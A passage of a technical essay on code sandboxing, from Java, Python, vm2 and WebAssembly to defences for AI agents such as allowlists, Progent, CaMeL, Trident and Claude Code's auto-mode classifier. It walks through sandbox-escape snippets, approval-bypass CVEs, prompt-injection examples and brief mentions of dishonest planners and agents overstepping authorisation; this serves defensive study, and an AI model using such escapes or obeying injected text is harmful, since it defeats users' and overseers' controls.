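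Elastic's sample policy shows how entitlements differ from stack inspection. A plug-in reaches the network through a separate client library, and only the library's module gets the network entitlement. Under Java's old rules, the plug-in would have needed it too, unless the library had used `doPrivileged`. Policies are now shorter, but a plug-in can reach the network through any library that will make the connection for it, so the library has to avoid becoming a confused deputy. Elastic presents entitlements as a way to limit the damage from a flaw that lets an attacker run code, a more modest aim than confining a hostile plug-in. It also warns that native code, meaning machine code from outside Java, can bypass the checks.

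Elasticsearch's design reflects some of the old lessons. Java's class loaders were central to the attacks of 1996, and Elasticsearch does not let outside plug-ins create them. In *I have a custom search plugin that I can install*, eereiter learned this after trying to grant that right. Some of the old frustrations have also returned. In *Stable analysis plugin with native library fails entitlements in Elasticsearch 8.19.12*, a developer reports that a plug-in requested the right to load native code but didn't receive it, and the server shut down.

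Other projects have split on whether to build a replacement for the Security Manager. OpenSearch, which began as a copy of Elasticsearch, replaced it in version 3.0, and developers of Apache Solr, another search engine, have proposed adapting OpenSearch's code. Apache Kafka's developers considered building a substitute but decided against it, calling the Security Manager "a flawed design" and telling users to rely on the process boundary.

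### The same retreat in other languages

Microsoft's .NET also used stack inspection, under the name code access security. Microsoft left it out of .NET Core, the rewritten platform it released in 2016, and out of every later version. In its guide for developers moving from the older .NET Framework, Microsoft explains that code can raise its privileges in too many places in the framework and runtime for the mechanism to count as a security boundary. It also mentions the burden on programs that never used the feature. Microsoft recommends virtual machines, containers and separate user accounts instead. The older framework still exists, but Microsoft tells developers not to rely on code access security there either.

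Python gave up earlier. Its `rexec` module ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions, so that a script could not simply call `open`. But Python lets a program examine almost any object, including the language's own machinery. In Python 2, this expression started from an empty list of values and produced a list of the classes loaded in the program, including the one for opening files:

```
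().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()
```

Python 2.2 greatly extended this kind of access in 2001. The release notes for Python 2.3 (2003) announced that `rexec` no longer worked, because the classes introduced in 2.2 had created ways to escape the sandbox and nobody had the time or interest to close them. Python 3 removed the module.

Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, tried again with pysandbox. After about three years, he announced in 2013 that it was broken by design. He had kept blocking escape routes until the restrictions made ordinary programs hard to write, and people still found ways out. His main reason was the size of the trusted computing base. Two directories of Python's source alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C, and one bug in them could be enough to escape. He advised running the whole Python interpreter inside an external sandbox instead. Some agent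 frameworks have since built their own restricted Python interpreters.

Ruby withdrew its sandbox mostly because few programs used it. The `$SAFE` variable set a security level, and level 4 was meant for running untrusted code. When the developer Shugo Maeda proposed removing that level in 2013, he said only one application used it, a blogging program called tDiary. tDiary's developer agreed to stop using it. Ruby 2.1 removed the level that year, and since Ruby 3.0 in 2020 `$SAFE` has been an ordinary variable with no effect on security.

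The JavaScript library vm2 ran untrusted code inside Node.js, the usual runtime for JavaScript on servers. It was popular, which gave attackers reason to study it. The library wrapped each object that passed between the trusted program and the untrusted code in a proxy, which controlled what the other side could do with the object. Every JavaScript object leads to the function that constructed it, and from there to a function that turns text into running code, so a single unwrapped object from the trusted side could give an attacker control of the whole process. In 2023 researchers repeatedly found such objects, for example in the information that Node.js supplies when an error occurs.

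Patrik Simek, who created the Node.js sandbox vm2, discontinued it in July 2023, citing the growing complexity of Node.js and flaws that the project could not fix. He later resumed work on it, and in January 2026 the project patched another critical flaw that let code escape the sandbox. vm2 had wrapped the callbacks of its own version of a promise (an object that stands for a result still to come), but asynchronous functions returned a different version whose callbacks it had not wrapped. Simek has warned users to expect more bypasses.

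These failures have much in common with Java's. The untrusted code shared a large, changing set of objects with the trusted program, and the sandbox's developers had to find every dangerous path through them, while new features kept adding more. But the maintainers had different reasons for withdrawing their sandboxes, and Ruby's case provides little evidence of whether attackers could have broken its sandbox.

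### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that browsers have run since 2017. Developers compile C, C++, Rust and other languages into it. Like Java bytecode, it passes through a checker before it runs, and it often runs in the same process as the program that loaded it. It therefore counts as a language-level sandbox, but it gives the code far fewer built-in functions than Java does.

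A WebAssembly program, or module, normally keeps its data in one block of bytes called linear memory. It cannot address memory outside that block. The runtime stores the module's instructions and the record of where each function should return elsewhere, so a buffer overflow cannot overwrite them. When a module calls a function by its index in a table, the runtime checks that the function has the expected type.

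The limit on addresses can be very cheap. Each memory access adds a 32-bit index, which the program computes, to a 32-bit offset fixed in the instruction:

address = start of linear memory + index + offset

The sum of the index and offset is always less than 2³³ bytes, or 8 gibibytes. A runtime can reserve that much address space for each module and mark the unused part as inaccessible. If the module tries to access that part, the processor stops it, so the code doesn't need to check each address against a limit.

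A WebAssembly module also has no ambient authority. It can calculate on its own, but to read a file or contact a server it needs a function that the host (the program running it) has passed in. A Java applet, by contrast, could call the whole class library, and its sandbox depended on checks inside that library.

WebAssembly also has a formal definition of what programs mean, which Dean and colleagues had found missing in Java. Haas, Rossberg and colleagues published it in *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (2017). A year later Conrad Watt used a proof assistant to check that the type system is sound, and found errors in the draft specification. The proof doesn't cover the compilers that implement the language, and one of the most serious known failures occurred in a compiler.

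In 2023 Wasmtime's developers disclosed that the server runtime's compiler could produce 35-bit addresses on common Intel and AMD processors, where the rules allow only 33. A hostile module could therefore read or write memory far beyond the reserved area. This broke the boundary completely, much like a type confusion bug in Java, although an attacker still needed something useful to be at those addresses.

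The functions a host gives a module can also have bugs. Wasmtime blocked modules on Windows from opening special device names such as `COM1`, but until 2024 it did not block the same names written with a superscript digit, which Windows also accepts. WebAssembly also does not protect a module from its own bugs. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) showed that an overflow can still corrupt a C program's data inside linear memory, where some standard defences are missing. An attacker who takes control of the module this way can misuse any function the host has given it.

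### RLBox

Firefox uses WebAssembly to confine parts of its own code. Browsers depend on many small C and C++ libraries that read fonts, spelling dictionaries or audio files. A flaw in any of them can let an attacker take control of the process that displays the page, but giving each library its own process would use a lot of memory.

Mozilla uses RLBox, a tool it developed with university researchers, to confine libraries within Firefox. It compiles a library to WebAssembly, translates the result back into C, and compiles that C as part of Firefox. This produces ordinary machine code that keeps WebAssembly's limits on memory access. By early 2022, Firefox confined five libraries this way.

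Besides separating the memory, developers had to add checks on the data Firefox received from these libraries. Firefox had always trusted them, so it might use a length from one as an index without checking it. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues describe the solution, RLBox, in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (2020). RLBox gives every value from a library the type `tainted`. The C++ compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value where Firefox expects an ordinary one, until a developer adds a check. The library can call back into Firefox only through functions that Firefox has registered.

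RLBox usually prevents Firefox from compiling if a programmer forgets a check, whereas the same mistake in Java left a security hole. The compiler does not verify that the check is correct, however, so a careless one can still let a compromised library pass harmful data to the browser. RLBox also works best for libraries that exchange little data with the rest of the program.

### Hardened JavaScript and object capabilities

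Hardened JavaScript has the same goal as vm2 but is based on Hardy's capabilities. In a language with object capabilities, ordinary object references serve as the capabilities, and code can affect things outside itself only through the references it holds. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, has worked on this approach for decades.

Ordinary JavaScript has plenty of ambient authority. Any script in a web page can send data over the network through a global function, and it can replace shared built-in functions, such as the one that sorts lists, with versions that spy on other code. Hardened JavaScript first freezes the built-in objects so that no code can change them. It then runs each piece of untrusted code in a compartment with its own global names. If the host supplies only a function for writing to a log, the code can calculate and write to that log.

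MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses the system to limit what each of its many libraries can access. This is the protection between libraries that Firmstone wanted to keep in Java. It needs no stack walk, because a library with no reference to the network cannot use it.

The method depends on finding every route to authority that does not go through an object reference. In 2023 the developers disclosed one that they had missed. JavaScript's `import(...)` loads another module by name, so the system searched the untrusted source code for it and rejected any program that used it. The search skipped `import` after a dot, since `thing.import(...)` is a harmless call to an object's own method. But JavaScript also has an operator written as three dots, and this got through:

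```
{...import("fs")}
```

On Node.js, a flaw in Hardened JavaScript gave a compartment with no rights the module for reading and writing files. Hardened JavaScript shares a process and a JavaScript engine with the code it protects. It therefore cannot stop a script that exploits the engine, and it needs other measures to stop one that uses Spectre. Caja, an earlier Google project with similar aims, ended in 2021 after Google had stopped keeping it up to date and people had reported several vulnerabilities.

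### Cloudflare's isolates

Cloudflare, a company that runs servers around the world, relies most heavily on a language-level boundary. Its Workers service runs many customers' programs in the same process, each program in its own isolate, a separate instance of the V8 engine with its own objects. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes of memory, so Cloudflare can run thousands of customers' programs on each machine. Giving every customer a separate process would cost far more.

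Kenton Varda, who designed the service, explained its defences in *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020). Customers can submit JavaScript or WebAssembly but no native code. Cloudflare uses seccomp and other Linux features to block the process that contains the isolates from accessing the disk or the network. That process can send requests only to other local processes, which act as brokers. Cloudflare also runs code from customers it trusts less, such as those on free accounts, in separate processes from the code of its large business customers. When Google publishes a V8 fix, Cloudflare aims to install it within a day.

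An attacker with a new V8 flaw could still read the data of other customers in the same process, because the outer sandbox protects only the machine, as it did in the first version of Chrome. After Spectre, browser makers decided that they could not accept this risk for websites. Cloudflare accepted it and tried to make Spectre attacks impractical. Its clock does not advance while a program is calculating, and programs cannot start threads to build their own clock. Researchers working with Cloudflare still leaked 120 bits an hour in a test. *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation against Spectre in the Cloud* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2022) reports this result and proposes detecting programs that behave like a Spectre attack and moving each into its own process.

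### Why these designs have lasted

| Design | What untrusted code can reach | Its memory | Process sandbox around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java's Security Manager | Most of the class library, which contains the checks | Shared with the checker | Not by default |
| WebAssembly | Functions that the host passes in | A separate block in the same process | In browsers; elsewhere the host decides |
| RLBox | Functions that Firefox registers | A separate block in the same process | Yes |
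| Hardened JavaScript | Objects that the host passes in | Shared | The host decides |
| Cloudflare's isolates | The functions that Workers offers | Separate objects in the same process | Yes |

All four newer designs avoid ambient authority, so their developers have much less to check. They can examine the whole of a small interface, whereas Stinner would have had to examine all of Python. A small interface can still be unsafe, as the three dots and the superscript digit show.

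Separate memory and an outer process sandbox limit what an attacker can gain from one mistake. An attacker who takes over a font library inside Firefox still has to escape from WebAssembly's memory and then from the browser's process sandbox. Hardened JavaScript has neither protection unless the host adds it. It has lasted, but it has fewer users than WebAssembly, so its survival is weaker evidence of security.

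Figma, a browser-based design tool, tried two of these approaches to sandboxing third-party plug-ins. In 2019 it began running plug-ins in the browser's own JavaScript engine, using an early relative of Hardened JavaScript to control which objects they could reach. Within months, researchers had found ways for a plug-in to reach objects outside the sandbox. Figma switched to a small JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, so that plug-ins no longer shared objects with the page. Plug-ins ran more slowly, but a leaked reference could no longer give them the page's authority.

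## 2023 to 2026: Restrictions written into agent frameworks

An agent framework can check a model's request before acting on it, whereas Java had to catch dangerous acts while untrusted code was running. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts its checks at this step because all of an agent's effects on the outside world go through tool calls. A program can test a tool call's name and typed arguments, while the reasoning behind the call is free text.

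A framework can intervene at three points:

1. Before the model replies, the framework chooses which tools to describe to it.
2. After the model replies, the framework reads the name and arguments of the requested tool. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such framework, reduces the decision to three outcomes: allow, deny or ask the user.
3. After the tool has run, the framework chooses how much of the result to show the model.

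Limits on what a tool can do while it runs mostly come from the operating system.

Withholding a tool works much better than telling the model not to use it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models on 200 tasks in which the agent was not authorized to use the most relevant tool. Without guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48 to 68.5 per cent of cases. With a list of permitted tools in the prompt, they still did so in up to 37 per cent. A proxy that hid the forbidden tools and rejected any request for them made it impossible to use them.

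Tools that an agent needs for some purposes but could misuse for others are harder to make decisions about. Frameworks have handled them in four main ways. Anderson's conditions apply to all four: the check should always run, the agent should not be able to alter it, and it should be small enough to verify.

### Command allowlists

Coding agents usually have a shell tool, which accepts any command as a string. A command allowlist names the commands that the framework will run without asking the user, such as those that list files or search text.

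The framework can apply the list to every shell request with little code, but it checks the text of a command before the shell interprets it. Java's library, by contrast, checked the name of the file it was about to open. In a shell, one command can contain another, variables stand for text that is filled in later, and an option can make a harmless-looking program start a different one. The framework has to account for all of this exactly, so its trusted computing base includes the shell's grammar and every option of every program on the list.

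Maintainers' advisories for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, record several wrong predictions. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the default list of safe commands was so broad that an attacker could read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) each describe a command-parsing error that let an attacker skip the approval prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reports that parsing errors also let attackers bypass a check meant to allow only commands that read data. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* lists another flaw, in which Claude Code compared the beginnings of file paths as text instead of working out where each path led.

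Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar problem. According to *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attackers could use shell syntax to get past the allowlist if a user had turned one on.

An attacker had to get text into the model's context to exploit the Claude Code flaws reliably. Security researchers reported several of the flaws, and the advisories don't show how often criminals used them. But the same kind of mistake kept appearing between August 2025 and February 2026, much as reflection flaws had in Java.

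Users also weaken the lists. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule for shell commands. It gives a figure of 5 per cent for rules that allow any command and another 43 per cent for rules that allow a language interpreter such as Python. An interpreter will run any program the model writes, so the two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent. Many Java developers had likewise given up and granted their programs every permission.

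### Restricted Python interpreters

Some frameworks let the model write a short program instead of requesting one tool at a time. One is smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. According to an older edition of the *smolagents documentation*, the model's code runs by default in the user's own environment, using a Python interpreter that Hugging Face rebuilt to be more secure. This interpreter runs the program one operation at a time and can block an operation before it happens. It also limits which modules (files of ready-made Python code) a program may import, although Hugging Face's *Python code executors* shows that developers can extend the list.

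This mechanism is the closest of the four to Java's sandbox. All of the model's code goes through the interpreter, but when that code calls a function in a permitted module, ordinary Python runs the function. The sandbox therefore depends on every permitted module as well as on the interpreter. The model's code also runs in the same process as its checker, so code that escapes can alter the checker, as in Java.

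NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes an escape from smolagents 1.14.0. An attacker could run any code on the host by going through permitted modules and functions, despite checks before and during execution. According to GitLab, version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw. The flaw resembles those in vm2, where one overlooked route to a powerful object was enough to escape.

Hugging Face calls the interpreter a "first layer" of security and warns that no solution is completely safe. NCC Group, a security consultancy, advises developers not to extend the list of allowed imports. It recommends that they limit the Python the model writes to logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools or other agents, and that they write a narrow tool for each outside service the agent needs.

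### Approval prompts

An approval prompt leaves the decision to a person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asks users for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, and this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic found that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this does not prove that users were careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. While the testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

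Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and people may be more careful with their own files than with a test environment. The decline during sessions is harder to explain that way. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they pay more attention when asked about a whole task than about a single command.

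Permission prompts do not always appear, either. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users had at some time bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. The agent can't approve its own commands when a prompt appears, but it writes the commands that the user has to judge. Users faced similar decisions with Java's applet warnings, but a developer using an agent may face dozens or hundreds a day.

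### Policy engines

A policy engine compares each tool call with a list of rules. In Progent, each rule specifies a tool, whether to allow or forbid it, and conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule may allow Slack messages only to a named person. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the engine blocks any call that matches no rule.

The right rules depend on the task, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

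A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, tests each proposal. Proposals that narrow permissions take effect automatically, and all others count as expansions and need approval.

Suppose a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack, which the solver classifies as an expansion. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the next policy allows messages only to that name, which is a narrowing. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. A rule permitting this would also be an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

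The solver cannot distinguish the useful policy expansion from the malicious one, because both come from the text of an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a model to filter hostile instructions out of tool results, and that handwritten policies are prone to error. The approval rule partly answers this objection, since a deceived model can't widen the policy by itself, but approval then depends on the user or an automatic setting.

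In Shi and colleagues' main test, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even though it approved every expansion automatically. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a person asked to approve them would have had few to review.

Progent can run inside the framework or as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy is easier to install but does not intercept calls to tools built into the agent. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a similar division, in which about ten lines of code in the framework send each call to a separate server that holds the policy. The agent then has no direct access to the policy, but enforcement still depends on the framework querying the server and applying its decision.

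### How far the comparison with Java holds

An agent's set of tools can be far smaller than a class library. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each has between 11 and 28 tools. A developer could write and review rules for all of them, which would be much less work than maintaining Java's permission checks.

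| Java's sandbox | Closest counterpart in a framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Library methods that had to ask for a permission check | The point where the framework calls a tool | One place can cover every call, if no tool goes around it |
| The Security Manager, in memory shared with untrusted code | The policy, in the framework's memory or on a server | A model's text cannot overwrite memory |
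| Permissions based on where code came from | Rules about tools and their arguments | All requests come from the same model, so their origin says little |
| `doPrivileged`, with which a programmer vouches for an action | The user's approval | The user judges one action at a time, often in a hurry |
| The stack walk | None in most frameworks | Text that influenced a request leaves no frame on any stack |

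The first two differences favour the framework, but a general-purpose tool can remove both. A shell brings back an interface as large as Java's, and a restricted interpreter puts the model's code back in the same process as its checker. Keeping the policy in a file doesn't protect it if one of the agent's tools can edit that file.

The last row describes a weakness that most frameworks share with Java. A policy that allows email to Bob allows it whether the user or a hostile web page supplied the address.

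### One email through CaMeL

The strongest case for restrictions in the agent framework is CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from. Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's April 2023 proposal to use two models, which he describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that an attacker could still corrupt the data. If the plan is to email Bob, for example, the plan would stay the same, but the quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

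In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. Willison gives the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the program is:

```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
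send_email(to = address, body = "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

Suppose the email contains a hidden line that gives the attacker's address as Bob's.

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, so the hidden line cannot add or change a step.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels `message` as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email, believes the hidden line and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter accepts it, because it has the form of an email address, and labels `address` as untrusted because it came from `message`.
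4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. The policy refuses, or the system asks the user.

The attacker has deceived a model, but the only result is a refusal or a question. Stack inspection would have missed this attack, as it missed the plug-in in Abadi and Fournet's example. CaMeL's labels work more like those of Pistoia and colleagues.

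Each label also records who may read the value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event that only the user and invited guests may see. Each policy is a Python function that checks a tool call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or denies the call.

CaMeL comes close to meeting Anderson's conditions. Only the interpreter can call tools, so the check always runs. An escape from the interpreter would still be serious, but the model that writes the program never receives the attacker's text, so the attacker has no direct way to write the code for an escape. In smolagents, by contrast, the model that writes the code may have just processed a hostile web page.

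This protection assumes that the planner is honest. In Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, a value that the planner writes into the program counts as trusted, so a planner with aims of its own could write in an address.

### What CaMeL's protection costs

AgentDojo, the usual test for such defences, has 97 user tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues combined these with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases in the first version. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

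*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put the completion rate at 67 per cent. Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival design, ran CaMeL's public code with two models:

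| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% | $0.012 |
| GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0.0% | $0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 86.6% | 86.8% | 0.0% | $0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CaMeL | 46.4% | 50.8% | 0.0% | $0.076 |

Nikolaou and colleagues got a similar result with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed 49 of the 97 tasks with CaMeL and no attack. These tests used different models from the original study, and in *Trident*'s test a refusal ended the run, whereas a real user might have approved the action. Even so, CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks these agents could finish when no attack was present.

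The email example shows one reason. If the email had given Bob's real address, the address would still have been labeled untrusted, and the program would have stopped at the same point unless the user's policy already listed it.

In the Sonnet rows, the model resisted all of these attacks without help, so AgentDojo can no longer measure what a defence adds to it. The defence may still be useful, because an attacker could devise stronger attacks against a particular model than AgentDojo's standard ones.

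According to Willison, CaMeL's designers acknowledge that prompt injection is not fully solved. Users have to write and maintain policies, and they will tire if asked too many questions. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, argue that large organisations with hundreds of tools would end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, which an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste in, and that it does not inspect the agent's final answer. A summary could therefore pass a malicious instruction on to a human reader.

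The most technical objection concerns side channels, which reveal information without sending it directly. For example, a program can leak a secret number by fetching a web page that many times, because the page's owner can count the visits. No single request contains the secret, so a policy that only checks the arguments for secrets would allow every request.

Nikolaou and colleagues object that each CaMeL policy applies to one call at the moment it happens, so it cannot naturally express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". They added a step that checks the whole program before it runs. In a security-team scenario, this step caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the score shows that the gap exists but not how much it matters in practice. Their check could reproduce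 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. Most of the other six depend on facts that the system learns only while the program runs.

### Trident and plans that depend on the data

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before the untrusted data is read, so it struggles with requests such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on the data in this way, so *Trident* introduces a benchmark called ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks do. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 of the 1,215 runs, its policy refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data.

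Trident uses three models. The planner never reads untrusted text, and the data model reads it but has no tools. The policy model writes the task's rules from the user's request before the other two start. A reference monitor, written in ordinary code, checks everything the three models produce.

The planner can revise its plan by asking the data model questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. The monitor counts each answer toward a limit measured in bits. An answer to a question with n possible answers counts as log₂ n bits, so asking whether the caterer's email contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three known suppliers sent it uses about 1.58. The planner cannot read free text, but it can pass a reference to the text to a tool if the policy allows it. The planner can thus pay the invoice, but the account number has to come from the company's own supplier records,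 so a false one in the email has no effect.

If β is the budget for answers and σ the budget for other signals, such as whether a call failed, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

sequences of visible actions, with everything else held fixed. Trident's designers proved this and checked the proof with Lean, a computer proof checker. The guarantee does not depend on any model behaving well. It depends on the monitor, the approval screen and a top-level policy that an administrator writes.

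The bound is loose in practice. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for other signals. Even the lowest total, 24 bits, allows nearly 17 million sequences, and a single bit can do harm if the policy permits a harmful action. The budgets were too high to affect the main tests, so the results came from the policies, the approval requests and hiding the text.

Across four models, Trident completed tasks in 54 to 74 per cent of runs under attack. Attacks succeeded in 3.4 to 4.8 per cent of runs when every request was approved, and in none when users were assumed to refuse any request that showed the attacker's action. Progent completed fewer tasks with each model, and attacks succeeded in 7.0 to 41.8 per cent of its runs when every policy update was approved. FIDES, which labels data much as CaMeL does, completed more tasks than Trident with Claude Sonnet 4.5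 when users could approve exceptions. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most about $0.05 without a defence.

Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so a real user would probably let through more than the ideal user. Trident's users would have less chance to tire, though, because the system prompted them only about once per attacked run.

An agent with aims of its own would be harder to contain. Trident's monitor approves a call on the user's behalf if all of the call's inputs are trusted, even when the call goes beyond the rules for the task. If the planner were dishonest, the firm limit would therefore be the administrator's policy, which has to be broad enough for every task in the organisation.

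No policy can secure a task where the user says only "do what Jane's email says", because the user has told the agent to obey the email and the framework cannot reliably distinguish Jane's instructions from an attacker's. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this kind, attacks succeeded in 13.9 to 27.8 per cent of runs when the test approved every request.

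## 2024 to 2026: Restrictions that depend on a model's judgement

Fixed rules fail on a request such as "do what Jane's email says", which calls for judgement. Developers have language models attempt that judgement in two ways. They train the agent's own model to prioritise some instructions over others, and they have a second model check actions before the framework carries them out.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

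An agent framework labels each message it sends to the model with a role. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from the model's provider, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Tool messages contain the web pages and files that the agent's tools return. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank such roles, with tool messages at the bottom, and called the ranking the instruction hierarchy.

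Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it with sets. Let B₀ be every possible reply, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the highest role down. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If a user asks for an answer in French, the model should comply, because some replies satisfy both instructions. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore the request. Java similarly allowed only what all the code on the call stack had permission to do, but its runtime computed those shared permissions in code. No program computes which replies a language model may give, and training only makes it more likely to give an allowed one.

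Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained a small model called GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which replies that earn a high score become more likely. Training worked like this:

1. A task supplied a high-priority instruction and left a gap for a lower-priority message.
2. An attacking model wrote a message for the gap, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and used the results to write a more effective one.
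3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final message several times.
4. A short Python program scored each answer by whether it obeyed the high-priority instruction.

A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything, so some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing these counted as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's average score on tests for excessive refusal fell from 95 to 83 per cent.

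The trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, up from 44 per cent before training. It did less well against people who could revise their attacks. Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers to try to make the models break a high-priority instruction. They usually offered a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type, shared among the workers who succeeded.

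| Model | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The monitor was the trained model itself, asked to judge whether each reply had followed the hierarchy. It reduced the number of tasks on which the workers succeeded, but only by less than half. A model that checks its own replies may well miss the mistakes it tends to make.

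### A second model that checks each action

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic says the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

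The classifier works in two stages, as besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower model then reasons about only the calls that the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, reported by gu-log (2026), the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. But adding the second stage also raised the share of simulated data thefts that got through from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent.

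Later tests give very different error rates. The highest come from a stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls, March | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, March | 17% | – |
| 1,000 simulated data thefts, March | 5.7% | – |
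| 1,053 planted dangerous commands, August | 11% | – |
| Simulated attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% | – |
| Stress test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The stress test used 128 scenarios that varied how many objects an action could affect and how risky the environment was. It counted an action as dangerous if it exceeded what the user had authorised, which is often hard to judge, whereas the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The results can therefore all be correct, and a single miss rate for the classifier means little without a description of the cases. The 17 per cent is also imprecise because it represents only about nine actions.

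The comparison with human approval favours the classifier more clearly. Most of Anthropic's paid testers had approved the planted commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that it allowed. Its performance also stayed the same as sessions grew longer.

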